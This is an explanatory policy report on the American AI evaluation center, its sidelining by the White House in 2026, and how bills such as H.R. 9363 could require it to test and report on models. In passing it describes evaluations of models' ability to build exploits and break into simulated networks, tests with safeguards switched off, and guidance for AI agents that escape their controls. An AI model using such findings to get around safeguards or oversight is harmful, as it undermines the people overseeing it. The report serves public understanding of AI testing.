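# Can a legislature make an unwilling government run an AI evaluation body? Mandates, appropriations and independence

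## The American evaluation center and how the executive has resisted its work

An AI evaluation body is a public office that tests artificial intelligence models. Its staff measure what a model can do, look for ways it could cause harm and try to get past its defenses. Most of these offices are not regulators and cannot stop a release or fine a company, so their influence depends on whether anyone with power reads their results. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American office, part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report calls it "the Center" under all three names.

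Presidents and ministers set up most government AI evaluation offices by their own decision, and they can also withhold funding from them, silence them or ignore them. A legislature that wants the testing to continue can pass laws and control the money, but it has to rely on the same unwilling officials to carry out its decisions. The United States is a useful case because in 2026 the White House sidelined the Center while members of Congress were trying to write it into law.

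### Testing a model

On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The Center finished testing it on July 8, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the tests in enough detail to follow.

The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not alter the answers. To check their configuration, they reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics, and reproduced the results. They then ran benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of these, ExploitBench, gives the model a version of V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) with a known security flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model has to build the most powerful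 attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and an attack earns credit for each of 16 abilities it demonstrates, up to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent.

Scores on single benchmarks are hard to compare across models and years, so the Center combined them using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even when they were not all given the same tests. On that scale, GLM-5.2 had about the same hacking skill as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

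A separate set of tests measured whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build a working attack but did not state a criminal purpose.

The tests also checked Z.ai's claim that its model, GLM-5.2, fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On a software benchmark that the Center wrote and that had not leaked into anyone's training data, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

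The Center did not need Z.ai's permission for any of this. American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so the Center depends on their goodwill to test them. For its comparison, it ran versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot use, with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. It probably could not have obtained these versions without the companies' help. The Center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the Center's functions. The same page limits the Center to leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

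### An office without a statute

American law distinguishes between mandates, authorizations and appropriations. A mandate is a duty to act that a law places on a named official, for example that the secretary of commerce *shall* test certain models. An authorization is a law that permits a program and may name a sum for it, but supplies no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency draw money from the Treasury for a stated purpose. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, Congress can authorize a program and then appropriate nothing for it, or order an agency to do a job and leave it to find the staff.

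Congress has appropriated about $10 million a year for the Center, but no statute creates it or specifies what it must test. Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would codify the Center, which means giving it a basis in statute. Until that happens, the executive can reorganize the Center without anyone else's approval, and it has done so twice.

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the name. In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that past governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer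 face such limits. At a House hearing in January 2026, covered by the trade publication MeriTalk, Obernolte said the office had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents, but he thought it unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency.

The third name followed the president's preferred terminology. An executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The exception for statutory documents reflects a limit on executive orders, since a president can use one to change the terms his agencies use but not to amend an act of Congress. An office named in an act would have kept that name in law, even if the executive called it something else.

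Renaming an office does it little harm. The executive is equally free to change the office's director, tasks and publications, and the events of 2026 in those areas mattered more.

### The record of 2026

Much of the story comes from people who would not give their names, so the evidence is uneven from one event to the next.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the Center's director in April and lost the job the same month. The White House stepped in to remove him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July. A Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, while the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says he was fired. All three accounts agree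 that he left within days. The motive is less certain. The Journal reports that "some officials" attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, but none of them spoke on the record.

In May the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They covered testing before and after release, as well as research on AI capabilities and security. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still describes its contents. Unnamed people familiar with the events told the Journal that White House officials wanted the page down while they completed an executive order. None of these accounts mentions the companies or the Center withdrawing from the agreements.

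Trump signed the order on June 2. It asks AI companies to submit advanced models to the federal government for testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, but companies may decline. It also told the administration to draw up a framework for the tests. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, citing Axios, reports that by early August the White House had met its deadline for the framework but had not said publicly what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials took the order to give a new group the work that the Center was already doing. Firmer evidence comes from a national security memo that the White House published in the same week, which names security officials in its section on AI threats and omits the Center.

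According to the people who spoke to the Journal, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the executive order into effect. The story was out by June 10, when *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a growing argument in Washington over who should assess powerful models. The White House answered the Journal on the record but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. No written version has appeared in this coverage.

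The Center still published evaluations after the June instruction. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17. Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The testers had the model attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. So either the June instruction exempted Chinese models, it did not last, or someone approved exceptions. Neither the Journal nor Transformer explains which.

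Shortly before the halt, the Center's main public assessment was already of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The July reports also include scores for American models as points of comparison. The evidence therefore does not quite show that the Center went silent about American models while continuing to report on Chinese ones. Judging by the website alone, the break came after July. In mid-November the latest model assessment on NIST's news list was still the one of Kimi K3, though the list may not be complete. The Associated Press wrote that month that the Center "has stopped publishing its research." As far as anyone can tell from outside, this was true of model assessments, but in October the Center and two security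 agencies had published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing.

Burns's successor also left, resigning after a few months, according to the Associated Press, which gives neither a date nor a reason. The successor was presumably Chris Fall, whom Transformer still described as the Center's lead in July, so the resignation presumably came after that. The resignation was not in itself an act of resistance, but the administration then appointed no permanent replacement, and the head of NIST has also served as the Center's acting director.

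Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, which does not name them. Their inquiry is easily confused with a public letter of August 3, in which five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, unclassified if possible, and argued that a predictable evaluation process needs "a statutory framework." As MeriTalk describes the letter, it concerns the restrictions and does not mention the Center's missing assessments.

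On October 4 President Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other leaders Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology program. The list did not include the head of the Center, which had no permanent director at the time.

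The best-documented refusal of the year concerns the June framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the start of November, Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents anyway. The group shared the letter with reporters, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

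*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran on November 8, says that someone recently asked officials at the Center to report informally to a White House office. Its sources for this are two former government officials with knowledge of the conversations, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working at the Center. The story does not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the Center. This claim has the weakest support in the record, and an informal request can't be checked against an organization chart. According to The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*, Cairncross was leaving that month to make room for a Defense Department official. Whoever succeeds him will decide whether to keep his reported unwritten order to stop publishing.

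The Center has always been part of NIST and still is, although the same Associated Press story calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department." A few paragraphs later, the story refers to the Center's "parent institute," whose head is acting director. NIST's news list in November refers to "NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards," and on November 24 the Center's page was part of NIST's website. According to Transformer, the House bill to codify the Center calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, which implies that it is still there. If the Center reports informally to the White House, it does so alongside its formal reporting line through NIST and the secretary of commerce. A law that gives orders to the Center will normally address the officials in that formal line, who may no longer be the people instructing its staff.

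### The administration's reasons

Parts of the administration's case are good. A model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a public report on how dangerous it is and where its safeguards fail could help people misuse it. The Journal describes the June halt as part of a tightening of control after Anthropic's Mythos and similar models proved capable of cyberattacks. It adds that Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for model evaluation to give more weight to security.

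However, the public learned of this reason mostly through reporters. When the Journal asked, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston spoke of a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross, but gave no reason for stopping the reports. The two July assessments are also hard to reconcile with a general argument that publishing such findings is dangerous. The Kimi K3 page reported that a model four days away from free download could occasionally carry out an entire attack on a small, weakly defended network. If that was safe to publish, there must be a narrower reason for withholding comparable findings about American models. The reason may be to protect the companies' trade secrets. Or it may be that outsiders can test an open model themselves but not a closed one, so a report on a closed model would tell them something new. Either could reasonably justify cutting parts of a report, but it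 is harder to see how either justifies publishing no report at all.

The Commerce Department criticized governments that hide behind national security when it announced the Center's new name in June 2025, but a year later national security was the explanation given for the Center's silence.

The White House was not hostile to testing itself. The June 2 order asked for more of it than before, and the Journal and Transformer both report, citing unnamed sources, that the Center's staff kept evaluating models internally. Transformer adds that the Center was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing, and concludes that the Center "isn't under threat" but has lost its place in the conversation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, differed from the security officials in worrying that overzealous testing by anyone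 would slow the release of new models. The executive was therefore divided, and "the White House" in these stories often means whichever faction had the most influence at the time.

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly supported the Center. In January 2026 he told the House science committee that codifying it was an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda. MeriTalk quotes him as wanting the Center to focus on technical standards, which he thought NIST was good at, and he said less about examining models for dangers. At another hearing in July, he was asked whether the Center had enough resources. He said it "can certainly benefit from more" and this time tied the need to testing, since the people who can do this work earn far more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That hearing took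 place about six weeks after the reported order to stop publishing, so Kratsios may have sincerely wanted a bigger Center without having any say over whether it could publish.

The last argument is that an office like the Center benefits from being close to the president. The Associated Press attributes this view to unnamed "others," who expect the closeness to bring the Center prominence and perhaps money. The argument is stronger than its sourcing, because the Center's trouble in the summer of 2026 was that powerful people made decisions without it, and an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency is far removed from those people. Closeness to a country's leader doesn't have to compromise an evaluation body, either. The chief technology officer of Britain's institute also advises the prime minister. Critics reply that closeness lets the White House alter or mute findings that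 the industry would dislike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees the appointments to the Super Intelligence Force as part of an effort to recast model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Both sides could be right, since the Center might gain influence but lose its ability to speak publicly. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether one wants the findings to reach the president or the public.

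The companies mostly wanted to keep the Center. OpenAI lobbied for it inside the administration and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer planning a release has some reason to prefer testing by a civilian body it already knows over testing by security officials who might hold the model back.

### Five forms of resistance

Nothing in how the Center was founded prevented the administration from doing most of this. No statute required the Center to publish its assessments, so an order to stop broke no such duty. Congress could impose such duties, but an unwilling executive has at least five ways of resisting, and a law that blocks one may leave the others open.

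The bluntest way for an executive to resist is never to create the body, or to create it and leave it without staff. The Center exists but has had trouble keeping people. The Associated Press mentions departures, and Kratsios's point about salaries would apply even under a president who supported the Center. Understaffing is therefore hard to prove as resistance, since a post may be empty because nobody wanted to fill it or because nobody applied.

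The executive can sideline a fully funded body, but it can also leave the body's money unspent. American lawyers call it impoundment when a president withholds funds that Congress has appropriated. Reporting on the Center in 2026 contains no accusation that the administration has done this. According to Transformer, the Center's money included a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects, in addition to its appropriation.

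Removing the head or leaving the post empty does different damage from a staff shortage. Tests continue under an acting director, but the office loses someone with the standing and time to object to White House instructions. The Center's acting director also runs all of NIST. The next director will know what happened to Burns and may be less willing to object.

The executive can also let an evaluation body do its work but withhold the findings from outsiders. The closest American parallel is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work. Unlike the Center, that office is legally required to put its annual reports online, but it took them down in 2026. Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open the collection, including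 reports that had been public for years. A defense official said foreign adversaries might use AI tools to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts that removed some 74 percent of the office's staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Donald Norcross, both of the minority party, wrote to him to demand answers. They could point to a law requiring publication, which nobody asking about the Center's reports could do, but that law had not kept the reports online.

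The last form of resistance is to leave the body out of decisions, which can happen even when the other forms are absent. In the summer of 2026 the government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer, drawing partly on Politico's reporting, attributes the outcome to a struggle among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, ranging from the cyber director to a presidential policy assistant, but not Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

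## Writing a duty to evaluate into law

Congress could give the Center's director a legal right to take part in decisions like the ones about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. It could also order the Commerce Department to test models and hand over the results. An unwilling official's obligations would then depend on details of the law's text, mainly its verbs, dates and qualifying phrases.

### How wording makes a duty

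In an American statute, "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" normally grants permission. An official who "may" evaluate a model can legally choose not to. The words that follow "shall" matter just as much, because they can cancel the duty.

Suppose Congress wants the government to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It could write that the secretary of commerce shall promote safe AI, but that only sets a goal, and a speech would arguably count toward it. It could write that the secretary shall evaluate frontier models, which requires a specific act, but one test in five years might be enough. Or it could write that the secretary shall test each frontier model within 30 days of its release and send the results to two committees of Congress. With that deadline, it would be easy to check whether the secretary had complied.

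A statutory deadline sets the date after which an agency is in breach. Without one, officials can keep saying that the work is under way. But someone has to enforce the deadline, and an agency that misses it usually still has the duty and does the work late.

Phrases such as "as the Director determines appropriate" leave the decision to the official. Drafters reasonably use them because nobody in Congress knows in 2026 which models will need testing in 2029, and a rigid list would limit the testers to old threats. But a director whom the secretary can fire will probably decide as the secretary wants.

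Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill to codify the Center, H.R. 9363, gained a phrase of this kind in committee. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wanted the Center's evaluations to cover AI systems that do AI research on their own. His text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), adds this subject only "as considered practicable and appropriate" and doesn't specify who decides. The same amendment requires the Center, without any such qualifier, to assess how far AI can contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

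### Naming an official

A designation directive is a legal instruction to name an existing office or official as responsible for a task. Legislators like them because they cost little and offend few people. The U.S. Senate's draft of the annual defense authorization, *S. 4784* (2026), contains an example. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Pentagon would have to name a senior official on adversarial AI by March 1, 2027, and build a governance structure for the subject by January 15, 2028.

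The Pentagon could meet the March deadline with a one-line memo naming someone who already has a full-time job. A directive that only requires an appointment gives that person no staff, money or authority. In November 2026, the Center would have complied with a law requiring only that someone be in charge, even though its acting director also ran NIST.

Designation is more useful for settling which office has a job and who can take it away. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as the lead agency for risks to the information technology sector (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The department's work might not change, but a later president could no longer reassign it by memo. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar plan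 to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, a statutory role in the government's program for tracking software flaws. The plan follows a contracting fiasco the year before.

Presidents also designate agencies to evaluate models. The executive order of June 2026 assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to build a classified benchmarking process for frontier models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It did not name the Center as a lead. Congress could give the work to the Center by statute instead, but it would have to make the assignment exclusive, which H.R. 9363 does not do. If the bill passed, the White House could still have the National Security Agency test the same models and read only that agency's reports.

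A directive works better when it requires a specific product by a set date. The defense authorization for fiscal 2026 set up a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to the congressional defense committees by the beginning of 2027, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The steering committee could still write a poor report, but Congress would at least know whether the report had arrived on time.

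### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). Later that month, the House Science Committee replaced the whole text with a substitute amendment, also by Obernolte, and approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Several of the substitute's changes go beyond the "conforming and technical changes" described in the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, based on a comparison of the introduced text (House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) with the substitute (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026).

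The secretary of commerce must establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of enactment. The secretary could probably comply by renaming the existing office, but after that no secretary could lawfully abolish the center without an act of Congress.

The secretary has three months from enactment to appoint a qualified director, so the deadline covers only the first appointment. It would not have set a date for replacing Collin Burns or his successor. The clause also does not bar the director from holding a second job.

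NIST must publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" within 180 days. Several of the director's duties apply only to covered systems, so the definition determines how far those duties reach. Under the introduced text, the head of NIST and the director could write it on their own. The substitute requires them to coordinate with the White House science office, the head of CISA and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force. Each of these officials could delay the definition, though none would have a formal veto.

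The substitute also made the definition more important, because it narrowed the director's duty to evaluate and improve security measures from AI systems in general to covered ones. If NIST never published the definition, the director could still evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system," a category the bill leaves to the director's judgment.

Under the bill, the director "shall" evaluate covered systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, a legal category that includes China. This is a binding duty, but the bill doesn't set a number of tests or a schedule, or require testing before release. Reports like those of July 2026 on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would satisfy much of the duty to evaluate foreign systems.

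The American case is harder because companies don't have to cooperate. The director must set up a process for companies to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. Without agreements, the Center could still test whatever a company sells to the public, but not unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off.

The bill lists seven kinds of threat that the director's security work must cover. Most are attacks on a model, such as tampering with it, copying it or using prompts to get around its safeguards. An amendment by Foushee would have added misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and sabotage by the model. According to the text posted by the House Science Committee, it would also have covered risks to children, as well as systems from "any other country," such as British or French models, which fall into neither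 of the bill's two groups. Foushee withdrew the amendment. The committee adopted her separate amendment on making models easier to explain and interpret, and one by Rep. Bill Foster that adds AI agents to the Center's work on testing standards.

The director gets no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and no government at any level may regulate an activity using information that a company supplied about it. So if the Center found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody would have to act. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, chairman Brian Babin presents the lack of regulatory power as a strength that preserves NIST's usual role. He has a point as long as testing is voluntary, since companies will share less with an office that might use the information against them.

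Both versions of the bill contain a clause headed "Optional publication," under which the director "may" release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate." The reported order of June 2026 to stop publishing assessments would therefore have been hard to challenge under this law. One could argue that Congress had given the choice to the director and not to the White House, but a director whom the secretary can remove is unlikely to make that argument.

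Even a willing director would face limits on what the Center could publish. Information that a company provides is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and the Center may publish it only with the company's consent. It isn't clear whether this covers a test score that the Center produced using a private version of a model, and a company with a bad score would have reason to claim that it does. The introduced text also required the Center to publish its standards and guidelines. The substitute drops that duty and has the Center support NIST's laboratories in developing them. It also requires the Center's publications to go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director finds this practicable and appropriate. The review could protect reports from political editing, but it could also be used to delay them.

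The bill's firmest reporting duty requires the secretary to send a report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees within 90 days of the president's budget each year. The report must describe new AI capabilities that affect national security, compare American systems with those of adversaries and identify gaps in the Center's staff. The secretary doesn't have to name any model in the report or make it public, although the committees could presumably release it themselves. The first report is tied to the fiscal 2027 budget, but its deadline has already passed, so the first deadline the secretary could meet would be the one for fiscal 2028.

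Under the bill, the director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This responds to the events of summer 2026, when others decided what to do about models that the Center had tested. The idea is good, but the passive wording doesn't specify who must include the director. Phone calls among senior officials and business leaders may not count as a "process", and the director could attend every meeting without influencing the decisions.

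The bill lets the secretary pay technical experts up to about the vice president's salary, which would help narrow the gap between government and industry pay. It also says the secretary "shall appoint not more than 15 personnel under this subsection." The secretary could comply by appointing no one, so the word "shall" doesn't require any hiring. Read literally, the cap might also cover ordinary staff, because the power to appoint them is in the same subsection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes it as a limit on "critical technical experts," which is surely what the drafters meant. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it.

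He did the same with an amendment to raise the authorized sum from $20 million to $100 million a year. He called the lower figure "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right one. Either sum would be only an authorization, so the legislature would still have to appropriate the money.

The bill authorizes money for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but the whole section, including the authorization, expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Center's mandate would end in December 2031, about nine months before the end of fiscal year 2032. The authorization would presumably lapse at the same time. The Center would then exist only as long as the executive chose to keep it, as is the case now.

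Sunset clauses make Congress revisit old decisions, which is sensible for a field that changes this fast. But they also help an executive who dislikes a program, because he can wait for it to expire, and renewing a law takes the same votes and signature as passing one. Congress kept a major cybersecurity law in force only until December 11, 2026, by attaching an extension to a temporary spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Lau and colleagues report that Section 702, a foreign surveillance authority with far more powerful supporters than the Center has, lapsed in June 2026 after Congress deadlocked.

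The table sorts the main provisions by how strictly they bind. "Enforceable" means that the text is definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the official complied, even if no one could take the official to court.

| Type of duty | Provision | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Establish the Center | 60-day deadline |
| Enforceable | Appoint the first director | Three-month deadline |
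| Enforceable | Publish a definition of covered systems | 180-day deadline |
| Enforceable | Report to two committees every year | 90 days after the president's budget |
| Conditional | Evaluate covered American and adversary systems | The definition; for unreleased American models, the company's consent |
| Conditional | Evaluate and improve security measures | The definition |
| Conditional | Include the director in interagency talks | The White House convening a formal process |
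| Discretionary | Publish evaluations | The director's judgment |
| Discretionary | Evaluate risks from autonomous AI research | What someone considers practicable and appropriate |
| Discretionary | Hire technical experts | The secretary's judgment, up to 15 people |
| Discretionary | Study moving the Center out of NIST | The secretary's judgment |

The bill's firm duties mostly create the office and its paperwork, while its duties to test models and report the results are softer. A hostile secretary could meet every deadline and still leave a Center that has a director and a definition but tests one Chinese model a year and publishes nothing. That would be a poor outcome, but better than the present one in one respect, because the next administration would inherit an office established in law with a mandate it could use.

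### The Senate bill, and where both stand

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on February 26. It would also give the Center a statutory basis, but for a different main purpose. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, puts voluntary standards first, along with benchmarks, evaluations and documentation for AI systems. The rest of the bill concerns research: shared testing facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and alliances with other countries.

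The Senate sponsors say they updated their bill to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the Center. H.R. 9363 gives the Center a seat in interagency talks and a focus on adversaries' models, but the sponsors' summary describes nothing similar. A Center built to the Senate design would look more like the rest of NIST, which is roughly what Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked for in January. It would be less useful to a Congress that wants to know what a particular model can do.

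The Commerce Committee reported an earlier version of Cantwell and Young's bill on December 18, 2024, eight months after its introduction and about two weeks before that Congress ended (U.S. Senate, 2024). Bills that haven't passed expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors had to start again. Other AI bills have also had to be reintroduced. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee* lists a small-business AI bill and an AI literacy bill among those that the House committee approved in the previous Congress. The literacy bill was back before the same committee in June 2026. FedScoop's *NIST bill for small business AI assistance passes House* reports that a new version of the small-business bill, which would have NIST prepare AI resources for small firms, passed the House in February, so the House is evidently willing to give NIST new AI duties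 when they threaten nobody.

H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" at an industry conference and hoped that a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Combining the bills could hurt the Center's chances, because the codification bill, which won a unanimous committee vote on its own, would pass or fail with much more contentious measures, including a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. By November, Rep. Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the package, was reworking its main safety bill and might go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

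At the start of December 2026, neither bill had become law or appeared close to a floor vote. Both will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The next Congress could take up the same text, but committees would have to approve it again.

### Getting a mandate past a president

Trump may not object to H.R. 9363. Kratsios has endorsed codifying the Center, and the bill leaves the administration so much discretion that it has little reason to oppose it. A president would be more likely to resist a bill that required the Center to test every frontier model and publish the results. Congress could still enact that requirement by overriding a veto or by putting it in a bill that the president is unwilling to veto.

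A president has ten days after receiving a bill, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime and he cannot return it. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto." A mandate that reached the White House in the last days of December 2026 would run that risk.

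Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That is fewer than one in five House Republicans but a quarter of those in the Senate, so the Senate is proportionally harder. Before any veto, a bill's supporters would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, or four Republicans if every Democrat agreed, so a mandate could pass and still fall well short of the votes for an override.

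It is hard to say how many Republicans would cross the president on AI. The 29–0 committee vote is weak evidence, because his own science adviser supports codification. A Senate vote on July 1, 2025 is better evidence. Senators voted 99 to 1 for Sen. Marsha Blackburn's amendment to strip a ban on state AI laws from the administration's tax and spending package (Bill Sponsor, 2025). So Republican senators will vote almost unanimously against an AI measure that the White House has a stake in. But the president still got to sign the larger bill, and overriding his veto of a new mandate would be a more open break with him.

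A popular bill can pass comfortably and still fall far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. In December 2026 Congress passed an overhaul of federal permits for energy projects and data centers. The House vote was 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Two-thirds of those voting would have been 284. Trump supported the bill and signed it on December 3, as announced in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026), but the same margin would not have overridden his veto of a bill he opposed.

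Supporters of unpopular or neglected measures try to attach them to a must-pass bill, one that members of both parties think the country can't do without. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. A president has to accept or reject a bill whole, so to block a clause about AI testing, he would have to veto the military's annual policy law.

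H.R. 9363 would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was passed as one division of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 over other matters, including legal protections for social media companies and the renaming of military bases. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Hardly any of those votes had to do with AI, and the AI provisions became law because members wanted the defense bill.

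A must-pass bill can get a mandate past a reluctant president if the negotiators of both parties don't object to it. Party leaders and the heads of the armed services committees negotiate the final text of the defense bill, and any of them may be able to keep a provision out. In December 2025 they included several AI and cybersecurity provisions but left out the block on state AI laws, even though Trump wanted it, according to MeriTalk. They also left out a renewal of the Technology Modernization Fund, the source of the Center's loan.

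The fiscal 2027 defense bill has attracted many AI proposals. Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about the security risks of frontier models. By the end of November, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the bill, while the administration had been loosening such limits. Congressional leaders have not made a comparable push to codify the Center.

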